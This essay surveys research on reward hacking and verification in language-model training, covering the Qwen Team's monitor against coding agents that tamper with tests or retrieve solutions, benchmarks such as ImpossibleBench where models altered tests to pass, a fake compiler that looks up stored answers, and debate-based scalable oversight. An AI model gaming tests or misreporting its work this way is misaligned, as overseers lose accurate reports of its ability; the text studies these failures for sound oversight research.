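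*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a mixed result in creative writing. In each round, a 4-billion-parameter judge picked the better of two stories by the generator, which was then trained to make that story more likely. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on readers' votes, rated the generators' progress. When the judge gave only its verdict, larger generators did better throughout. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter generator reached the highest score but started to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones at about step 460, near the end of training.

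Premise 3 predicts the second pattern, but Raychev and colleagues could not identify its cause. They measured progress in training steps, while Gao and colleagues measured it in distance from the starting model, so the results need not conflict if large generators sometimes move further per step. The 32-billion-parameter model may itself have been exploitable. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94 percent of the stories from the generator's highest-rated stage began with the same line.

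Size may also affect what kind of exploit a model learns. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. If larger models rely on subtler features, their exploits would be harder to notice even if they were no more common.

The studies that found no effect of size tested a narrow range of sizes. The largest generators that Gao and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues used were only about five times the size of their smallest, while Pan and colleagues' largest models were at least a hundred times the size of their smallest. The narrower studies could easily have missed a gradual trend, or a sudden change at some larger size. Still, nothing in these language-model experiments suggests that exploitation grows steadily with the number of parameters.

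### The Qwen Team's monitoring experiment

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective, based partly on an experiment with its software-repair tasks. The reward in these tasks depends on tests of the final code, which can't detect whether a coding agent worked out the repair or found it somewhere.

After removing the most obvious leaks, such as records of later changes to the project, the team reviewed the agent's attempts for suspicious behaviour. Attempts in which the agent interfered with the tests or the grading setup passed 41 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall, perhaps because the agent tried this mainly when it was already stuck. The agent retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but 72 percent of those passed, so reinforcement learning could still be expected to encourage this shortcut.

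For the main experiment, the team added a monitor that examined everything the agent did during an attempt, including its commands, the files it opened and its use of the internet. If an action matched a known pattern of looking for the answer, the agent received a penalty. At regular intervals during training, another model inspected a sample of attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list of known patterns.

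The table gives results on three sets of repair tasks, as percentages of all attempts. A clean pass is one that the monitor did not flag.

| Tasks | Clean passes, no monitor in training | Clean passes, monitor in training | Flagged passes, no monitor in training | Flagged passes, monitor in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 |
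| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 |

A developer without a monitor would see only the total pass rate, which includes both clean and flagged passes. On average, this rate fell from 68.79 to 61.09 percent, so the monitored agent looks worse on test results alone.

The effect on the agent's real ability is less certain, because the unmonitored agent may have been able to solve some of the tasks with flagged passes without a shortcut. If it could have solved all of them, monitoring lowered the honest success rate by 7.7 points, and if it could have solved none, monitoring raised it by 20.3. The true effect is probably between these figures. The monitor is also used to decide which passes are clean both during training and in the final comparison, so an agent that learned a shortcut missing from the list would avoid the penalty and have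 its passes counted as clean. Testing both agents in an environment where the known shortcuts don't work would give a more independent comparison.

Changes during the unmonitored run are better evidence that hacking did harm. Late in training, its clean passes fell sharply, while its overall pass rate could stay high. The monitored run had no such collapse. In the unmonitored run, the reward had stopped tracking honest solutions, and further training on it apparently replaced them with shortcuts.

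The collapse is the kind of failure premise 3 predicts, but the experiment followed one model during training rather than comparing a weak model with a strong one. More training gave the agent more chances to find shortcuts and rewarded it each time one worked. With enough attempts, the same could happen to a weak agent. The experiment shows that a fixed verifier can fail under continued optimization, and that watching how the agent works can prevent that failure. It remains unknown whether a more capable agent would have reached the collapse sooner.

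### Two benchmarks that seem to disagree

Two benchmarks that compare finished models appear to contradict each other. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found less hacking in stronger models. Coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written description required. The measure of hacking is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

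Nearly all the models passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was larger. (Model strength was ranked by MMLU, a test of general knowledge and a crude measure of coding ability.) The gap also grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although individual results varied widely.

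Much of the gap has little to do with exploiting a verifier. In a typical failure, an agent built a database program that could join tables, group rows and filter results but could not combine these operations in one query. It passed every visible test and 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call this a moderate form of reward hacking but note that the agent wasn't deliberately gaming the tests. Deliberate exploits were rare. The most extreme was a supposed compiler that only looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

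That example also shows the effect of optimizing for the visible test score. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept the candidate with the best visible score, so it chose the false compiler over the real one. Across the benchmark, longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in some settings they widened it. Adding visible tests for combinations of features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 to 9 points but widened it on the compiler task by 25 points.

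Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, found the opposite, that more capable models generally cheated more on realistic software tasks. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written description, then told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions. GPT-5, which did best on the original tasks, cheated on 76 percent of one set of altered tasks and 54 percent of another.

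Two newer and more capable Claude models were exceptions, cheating less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Instructions also had a large effect. On a set of shorter programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under the loosest wording, but 1 percent of the time when told to stop and report flawed tests. The model was equally able to cheat in both cases, so the instructions changed only its tendency to do so. Letting GPT-5 hand a faulty software task back to a person cut its cheating on those tasks from 54 to 9 percent, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

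*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also suggests that a model's tendency to hack doesn't simply follow its ability. In its 21 text games with planted exploits, a model's hacking rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out for hacking rarely and winning often by honest play.

The benchmarks disagree mainly because they give models different chances to succeed honestly. Suppose a model solves a task honestly with probability q. If it fails, it tries a shortcut with probability u, and the shortcut works with probability e. The share of attempts that pass through a shortcut is then

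(1 − q) × u × e

Here u is a model's tendency to hack and e is its ability to hack. Suppose a weak model and a strong one have the same tendency, u = 0.5. This value and the other figures in the table are invented.

| Model | q on ordinary tasks | e | Hacked passes, ordinary tasks | Hacked passes, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8% | 10% |
| Strong | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5% | 45% |

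The strong model hacks less on ordinary tasks because it can usually solve them without hacking. On impossible tasks, q is zero for both models, and only the strong one is good at finding a way around the tests. *SpecBench* resembles the ordinary case, since every task has a real solution and stronger models are more likely to build it. *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that are impossible by design. The formula leaves out agents that take a shortcut before trying to solve the task, as some of the Qwen Team's agents may have done. But it shows how the model that hacks less on ordinary tasks can hack more on impossible ones, without any change in either model's tendency to hack.

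Training can also change how often a model exploits its verifier. Zhao and colleagues cite one study in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. In another, a model first trained to imitate data containing 1 percent cheating went on to hack heavily during RLVR. Good instructions may therefore be enough to control a finished model but not to prevent exploits in a training run where shortcuts keep earning reward.

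Training on a fixed set of tasks moves a generator towards the favourable case, because it needs fewer shortcuts as it improves. Trainers must then supply harder tasks, which move it back. If new tasks lower the strong model's q from 0.9 to 0.3, its share of hacked passes rises from 4.5 to 31.5 percent, even though the model is the same and the tests are equally flawed. Faulty tasks are worse, because if a task has no honest solution, only hacks can pass. When one attempt in a group passes such a task, training reinforces the hack and makes every honest attempt less likely.

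## Whether checking keeps pace with producing

If models become better at judging as fast as they become better at producing, a developer whose generator has outgrown its verifier can replace the verifier with a newer model. The hope that judging will keep pace rests on the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, calls this the asymmetry of verification and thinks it is becoming one of the most important ideas in AI, now that reinforcement learning works on many kinds of task.

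### Four tasks

Checking is easier than producing only if it takes less work and people agree on what counts as passing. A sudoku meets both conditions. Solving one can take a lot of trial and error, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once. As grids get larger, the work of solving them grows extremely fast, as far as anyone knows, while the work of checking them grows roughly in line with the number of cells.

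A long proof also meets both conditions, though less easily. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that finding a proof requires discovering a whole chain of deductions that fits together, while checking one only requires confirming that each step is valid. With ten plausible moves at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible chains to search but only 50 steps to check. But the checker has to be extremely reliable, because a reader who wrongly objects to one valid step in 1,000 will reject 39 percent of correct 500-step proofs.

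Running a large program on one input takes little compute, but the program has to work on every input, and a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ of them. A checker, unlike the programmer, can't choose a method that is easy to reason about and has to deal with whatever program it is given, including one written to hide a fault. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models often fail to show what is wrong with a subtly faulty program, even when they can solve the same problem from scratch. People also agree only partly on the standard a program should meet, since a specification never covers everything they want.

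A business strategy may be harder to check than to produce. A consultant can write a plausible one in an afternoon, but finding out whether it works can take years, and the result also depends on competitors and luck. Even then, the owners and the staff may disagree about whether it succeeded. Literary quality is also hard to check. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, but nobody can measure objectively whether such preferences are right.

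| Task | Cost of a check, compared with solving | Agreed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Much lower | Yes |
| Long proof | Lower, if every step is written out | Yes |
| Large program | Low for one input, very high for all inputs | Partly |
| Business strategy | Often higher | No |

A more capable model can make checking easier. For example, it might read a proof faster or predict a strategy's profits more accurately. But it can't settle how much profit a company should give up to save jobs, so capability alone doesn't supply a verifier there.

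### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a generator improves when a judge throws out some of its answers. Let J(f) be the average score of generator f. The generation-verification gap between f and a judge g is

gap(f, g) = J(f, after filtering by g) − J(f)

In an example from Song and colleagues, a model answers a question about babysitting wages five times and is right three times, so its accuracy is 60 percent. The judge accepts two of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7 percent, so the gap is 6.7 points. They also define a relative gap, which divides the gap by the difference between the model's original accuracy and 100 percent. Here that is 6.7 out of 40 points, or 17 percent.

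They measured both quantities for models judging their own answers to mathematics problems, with 128 answers per problem. The models came from several families and had only been pretrained. The smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers, although they solved a fair number of problems. Among the others, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, provided the judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a score. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

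The rise in the relative gap looks like evidence that judging improves faster than producing, but some of it is automatic. As before, let r be the chance that the generator is right, and let a and b be the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers. For a single problem,

gap = r(1 − r)(a − b) / (ra + (1 − r)b)

relative gap = r(a − b) / (ra + (1 − r)b)

Suppose a judge always accepts 90 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones. If the generator's accuracy rises from 20 to 90 percent, the absolute gap falls from 11.0 to 4.2 points while the relative gap triples from 14 to 42 percent, even though the judge has not improved.

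A fairer test varies the generator and the judge separately. Song and colleagues did this with Qwen2 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows the gap in points, with generators in rows and judges in columns, both labelled by parameter count.

| Generator | Judge: 0.5 billion | Judge: 1.5 billion | Judge: 7 billion | Judge: 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.1 | +21.6 |
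| 1.5 billion | +0.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +15.1 |
| 7 billion | −1.4 | +1.6 | +2.0 | +5.3 |
| 72 billion | −3.1 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.3 |

Larger judges help every generator more, and larger generators get less from every judge, with one small reversal. Some of the second effect is also automatic, because a better generator leaves fewer errors to remove. That does not explain the negative figures. By the formula, the gap is negative only when a is smaller than b, so the smallest judge was on balance more likely to accept the largest model's wrong answers than its right ones. This directly supports premise 3, since the same judge did no harm to generators of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

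Models that judged their own output gained between 2 and 3 points at every size from 1.5 billion parameters upwards. So on this task, judging roughly kept pace with producing but did not improve faster.

How much checking helps depends on the task as much as on the model. On four-by-four sudokus, Qwen2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from checking their own grids, even though a short program can do this check perfectly. Filtering raised the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8 to 25.8 percent. Song and colleagues suspect that the smaller models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked sudokus. On trivia questions, filtering raised accuracy by less than 1 point for every model, although accuracy ranged from 6.5 to 41.5 percent. They suggest that checking adds little here because a model either knows a fact or doesn't.

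When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on answers the models had generated and accepted themselves, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast for models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models could not recognize answers that were rare but correct. A larger model starts from a higher level, but it does not get more rounds of improvement from its own judgment.

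### Facts that a model half knows

Davidson and colleagues qualify the finding on trivia. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on sentences that stated them. The models learned to recognize a correct statement before they could produce the fact, but with more training, production usually caught up. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they soon lost the ability to produce the invented ones but could still recognize many of them.

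The same pattern appeared in leading models from early 2026. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When checking scores, it accepted 80 percent of correct ones and rejected 88 percent of incorrect ones. The models were good at both recalling and checking well-documented facts, such as recent stock index prices, and the gap was small. They had seen too little about most lottery numbers to do either reliably.

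The two studies also tested different errors. Song and colleagues had models judge their own wrong answers, which are the ones most plausible to them, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. A model may well accept its own errors even if it rejects those supplied to it.

More knowledge doesn't always make a model a better judge. Davidson and colleagues changed a fact and trained models on the new version. The models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted both versions as correct, since nothing in the training text indicated that the old one was now false. A judge with this weakness would accept outdated answers even if it could answer the question correctly itself.

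### Judging themselves and judging others

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared models as judges of their own answers, of answers from the same family, and of answers from other families. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. Their measure, verifier gain, is

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − generator's accuracy

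This estimates the improvement from having a generator retry until the judge accepts an answer. It corrects for the base-rate effect, where any judge's acceptances look reliable when the generator is strong.

When the measure is calculated over many problems at once, it can show a gain even if retrying would not help. Suppose a generator always solves one problem and never solves another, and a judge accepts all its answers to the first and none to the second. Every accepted answer is right, so the measured gain is 50 points, but more attempts would not improve the results on either problem. Still, when Lu and colleagues compared the measure with actual retries for 144 pairs of models, the two agreed well once the generator was allowed ten attempts.

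Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in another model family. Better problem solvers were generally more accurate judges, but they were no more useful as judges of their own answers. Stronger solvers accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or related models, and slightly fewer of those from other families. Similarity seems to be part of the reason, since judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like those of the model they were judging.

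Reinforcement learning strengthened the pattern. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after training for reasoning. The training made the models much better at solving problems and better at judging answers from other model families, but it reduced how much they gained from judging their own answers.

This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gap grows with pretraining. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered older models without reasoning training. They suggest that a second check finds little when a model already checks its work while solving a problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", which appeared in 96 percent of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73 percent of those by DeepSeek models, but in only 1 or 2 percent of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

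A model can therefore gain little from self-judging even if it judges well, because its judgment may already have improved its answers. Even then, the developer needs a separate verifier to catch the remaining errors, because the model missed them the first time.

A judge from another model family is a better choice, but its advantage may not last. Research on weak supervisors found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) warns of a related safety risk, that AI overseers may share blind spots with the systems they monitor.

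### Which errors a judge misses

Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of problem difficulty, generator strength and judge strength on judging. They had 15 models judge one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about texts.

Problem difficulty mainly affected whether judges accepted correct answers. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined closely, a judge often worked out its own solution and compared it with the answer it was judging. On a hard problem, the judge's solution was more likely to be wrong, so it rejected a correct answer that disagreed. When a judge works this way, checking an answer is no easier than solving the problem.

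The generator's strength mainly affected how often judges caught wrong answers. For one judge, as reported earlier, that rate fell from 68 to 17 percent. Weak generators contradicted themselves, which exposed their mistakes. Strong ones made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so the result read like a good solution.

Stronger judges helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent (guessing scores 50). When the generator was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a judge than the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and filtering never added more than about 10 points.

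Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that a moderately better judge may add almost nothing once the generator's errors have become subtle. The results aren't enough to establish their broader conclusion that making judges larger can't overcome the basic difficulties of verification. GPT-4o is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, and a plateau among judges that mostly fail hard problems is weak evidence about judges that can solve them.

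### Overseers weaker than the model they judge

A weaker model or a person has to oversee the strongest model. Scalable oversight research looks for procedures that let such an overseer judge reliably. In debate, the best-known procedure, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which both human and model judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

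Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat it. They score the players with Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to predict results from the difference between two ratings:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven.

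Each model gets one rating as an overseer in the game, another as an opponent, and a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models. Engels and colleagues then fit a line that relates skill in the game to general ability. The line is flat for models too weak to play, then rises with general ability, and flattens again once further ability brings no advantage, as in noughts and crosses between perfect players.

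In debates about common misconceptions, judges' ratings rose with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. If greater ability helps judges but not debaters, oversight should become easier as models improve. Recchia and colleagues object that the questions stayed equally hard throughout. A more capable judge may have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating an argument. This advantage would vanish on questions that no judge could answer unaided.

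Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could supervise a model much stronger than the first overseer. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to oversee an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Whether the chain helps depends on how much the task favours the overseer. Suppose that the task gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points stronger in a single step then succeeds 50 percent of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 percent of the time each, or 58 percent together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 85 percent of the time each, but only 52 percent together. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, one step succeeds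 9 percent of the time and two steps 6 percent, so adding steps lowers the chance of success.

Engels and colleagues estimate a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate at a general gap of 400 points. This is much higher than their estimates for three other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would win half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. Oversight therefore adds less than 2 points to the debate figure. They calculated this figure from fitted lines, assuming that the steps are independent, and nobody has run the chain itself.

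The best procedure may depend on the size of the gap between the judge and the models it judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. The weakest judge did 6.3 percent better on average with this procedure than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse. Apparently, only the stronger judges could learn from opposing arguments. These figures come from one pair of debating models.

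Most of this research measures how accurate a judge is, which is only a first step towards training a model on the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate, consultancy and judging the answer alone as sources of reward for such training. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading lab using such oversight procedures in production.

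### Human judges

Most model judges still imitate human judgments. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues that people are fast becoming the weakest part of supervision, because models' outputs are getting longer and more complex, and the errors people make under time pressure end up in the models they train.

Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can improve on a model that is usually right. In their first study, 192 people answered two-option questions on medicine, two branches of law and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after talking to a model. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers. Showing them arguments for both answers did not raise their overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong.

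The second study gave people much better conditions. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. They first saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that such answers were usually right. They scored about 74 percent, and a list of suggested points to research made no difference. When the model was wrong, research often made people more confident in its answer. They seem to have counted every true detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. This confirmation bias persisted despite a bonus of $15 per correct answer.

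Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73 percent. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers in the main study, and two scored lower than almost all of the freelancers. The group is too small to prove much, but the results suggest that seeing the model's answer first may hold good researchers back.

These were non-experts working with models from 2023, and experts might do better. But there are reasons to doubt that human judges will keep up. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model did better together than either did alone. On factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering what they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which works only while people know things that the model doesn't. This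 fits a review of 106 other experiments, which Recchia and colleagues cite. It found that people and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging about people. It kept the debaters the same and measured what each judge knew about the topic beforehand, so that prior knowledge would not be mistaken for good judgment. If its result holds up, experiments that use weak models in place of human judges may underestimate how much debate can help people. They would also be a poor guide to how model judges will handle questions they can't already answer.

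### When the gap stays open

According to the formula, the gap disappears if the generator is always right or always wrong, or if the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Harder tasks can prevent the first case, since the generator will again get some answers right and others wrong. Whether the judge can still tell them apart depends on how it checks.

If the same procedure can check any answer, the generator's strength hardly matters. The rules of sudoku are just as easy to apply when a stronger solver filled in the grid. Once a model can apply them reliably, it can check grids from solvers far stronger than itself, and the gap between checking and solving should remain as long as solvers sometimes fail. The same is true of a proof with every step written out. For tasks like these, more capable models do become good verifiers, but only above a threshold that small models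 don't reach.

If the judge instead has to solve the problem again, or go by whether an answer seems convincing, it has to improve along with the generator. A model of similar strength can serve as the judge only while its mistakes differ from the generator's. A person can do so only while they know something the model doesn't, or can look it up without being swayed by the model's answer. Checking large programs is partly this kind of problem, because running tests is a fixed procedure but deciding what to test is not.

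Where people don't agree on a standard, there is no fixed r to measure. For example, a more capable judge of business strategies may be more consistent and persuasive, but somebody still has to tell it what the company wants.

Apart from the Qwen1.5 models that trained on their own verdicts, the generators in these experiments had not trained against their judges. Such training can teach a generator to exploit a judge's weaknesses, so a judge that keeps pace with a fixed model may still fall behind one that trains against it for thousands of steps.

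When the gap closes, a model has nothing more to gain from its own verdicts, but correct verdicts from outside can still help it. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, compared training on correct verdicts with training on worked solutions, without assuming that judging is easier to learn than producing. They proved that for some starting models the advantage of verdicts grows at least as fast as the square root of the attempts' length, so quadrupling the length at least doubles the advantage. The starting model must produce varied solutions and have a reasonable chance of beating its own average. As models take on longer tasks, correct verdicts from outside become more valuable, including on tasks where the models can no longer supply them.

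## Verifiers that are rebuilt as models improve, and verifiers that need not be

When a generator becomes too capable for its verifier, a developer can rebuild the verifier or look for tasks where the same verifier will keep working as the generator improves. *The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that developers of coding agents should keep improving the verifier for as long as they train the generator, because a perfect verifier is unrealistic. The team calls this approach co-evolution.

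### One cycle of repair

The developer trains the generator against the current verifier for a set number of steps, then pauses and samples rollouts that passed, since any false positives are among them. The developer rechecks the sample by other means, such as human review, a stronger model or tests that take more compute. If several of the rollouts are wrong for the same reason, the developer adds a test or rule to catch such errors, or retrains the verifier on the new examples. Training then resumes until the next check. With a strong generator, the sample should also include rejected answers, since many of them may be right.

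If an exploit accounts for 1 percent of passes, a sample of 100 passes has a 63 percent chance of including it. At 0.1 percent, the chance falls to 10 percent. A rare exploit will therefore usually go undetected until training has made it common, and by then the generator has to unlearn it.

The Qwen Team ran this cycle for the monitor in its software-repair experiment, sampling mainly attempts that had passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team compares co-evolution to adversarial training, in which one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. There, the developer always knows which images are real, so the second network gets correct labels automatically. No such labels exist for a coding agent's work, so they have to come from the recheck, which helps only if it is right where the verifier is wrong.

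### Verifiers for web pages, daily work and whole projects

Unit tests can't check whether a web page looks right. The Qwen Team first used a model that read a page's code, looked at screenshots and scored the page against a checklist of about 26 items. Over 671 tasks, its scores ranked eight models in much the same order as people did. But it agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual head-to-head comparisons, and reinforcement learning depends on comparing individual answers. Generators trained with judges that saw only code and screenshots also learned to inflate their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code.

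The replacement tests the page by using it. One model plans a list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. A browser carries them out and records the result, and a judge model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. A generator trained on these scores did better on test tasks, and the length of its code stayed stable. The team also used the judge to pick the best of four pages for each task and fine-tuned an existing model on its choices. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84, but there was no comparison model fine-tuned on randomly chosen pages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the judge. To save time and avoid accumulating errors, the planner chooses every action before it sees how the page responds, so the new judge might still give a high score to a page that works only along the most obvious path.

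For everyday programming, the team used feedback from the people who requested the work. It collected 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at the company worked with a coding assistant, and had a model label the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative. After the opening request, 76.6 percent of replies were neutral, 20.0 percent negative and 3.5 percent positive, since satisfied users tend to move on to the next request.

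The team then compared two ways to train on these sessions. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model to imitate all of the assistant's work, whether or not the user approved of it. The other method made the approved stretches more likely and the disapproved ones less likely. On one internal benchmark, the model from ordinary fine-tuning solved 14.8 percent of tasks and the other model solved 28.1 percent. The gap was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where they solved 54.2 and 59.8 percent. Leaving out the disapproved stretches gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning, apparently because even rejected work contains a lot of useful code.

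User feedback partly updates itself as models improve, because when an assistant stops making one kind of mistake, its users start to complain about the next. But users can only report mistakes they notice, so their feedback can miss subtle ones.

For whole software projects, the team's verifier is an agent that inspects the code, runs its own tests and gives a score. The team evaluated the agent by having it choose the best of up to four versions of each of 104 projects and comparing its choices with the results of the projects' original tests. Each revision of the agent's instructions addressed a fault in the previous one. At first the agent often read the code without running it. Then it tested individual functions but missed when the project as a whole failed. Later it sometimes fixed the generator's bugs before scoring the project, or wasted its limited context on code it didn't need.

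The share of correct choices rose from 57.9 percent with the first revised prompt to 67.4 percent with the fourth. It fell to 59.6 percent with a fifth prompt that added long lists of forbidden commands, and the team concludes that too many rules overwhelm the model. But with about 100 tasks, each figure has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and in a later comparison the fourth prompt scored 62.6 percent with what appears to be the same model. The average quality lost through wrong choices did not fall between the first and fourth prompts. However, the agent's ranking of all the versions agreed more closely with the tests after each revision up to the fourth, and almost as closely after the fifth. The earlier revisions therefore probably helped, but it is doubtful that the fifth did harm.

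These results show the weak claim about supervision, that better verifiers can produce better models. They are weaker evidence on whether a verifier must be rebuilt when its generator improves, because the team built these verifiers for different kinds of task and did not follow one generator as it got stronger. The monitoring experiment comes closest to testing this, because the team updated the verifier while the generator was training.

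### Training both together

A single model can also learn both jobs. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a program, write tests for it and revise the program using the results, for up to three rounds per problem. They rewarded the programs for passing trusted tests, and the model's own tests according to how many a known correct solution passed.

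On its own, the second reward would favour tests so easy that any program passes them. Jin and colleagues therefore gave a round of tests extra reward if the next version of the program was better, which favours tests that expose real faults. They also didn't apply the test reward to the program-writing steps, so the model wasn't rewarded for writing trivial programs that are easy to test.

During training, the share of the model's tests that were valid rose from about 50 to nearly 88 percent, and its programs also improved. On recent contest problems, it solved 34.8 percent with its first program. Up to 25 rounds of testing and revision raised that to 38.7 percent and never broke a correct program. The same starting model trained only on outcome rewards solved 32.8 percent.

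The generator and verifier improved together here, but both depended on trusted tests and a correct solution for every training problem. The tests and solutions kept the verifier from drifting towards whatever the generator produced. Because it needs them, this kind of training is limited to problems that somebody has already solved, although the finished model can test its programs without a reference solution.

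Proofs in ordinary mathematical language are harder to verify because no program can check them mechanically. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, using experts' scores as the correct answers. The verifier could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing a fault to justify it. To prevent this, the team added a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the reported faults exist. They then used the verifier's scores to train the model that writes the proofs.

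As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times independently, and the meta-verifier checked the faults that the verifier reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof received full marks. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts, and used the labels to train the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

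The procedure works because many attempts catch more than one does. If a single analysis finds a certain flaw with probability 0.2, at least one of 16 analyses finds it with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁶ = 0.97

Training on the resulting label can then teach the next verifier to find such flaws in one attempt, so a verifier with enough extra computation can supervise its own successor. But if a single analysis has zero probability of finding the flaw, running more analyses doesn't help. The flawed proof gets full marks, and the next verifier learns to accept it.

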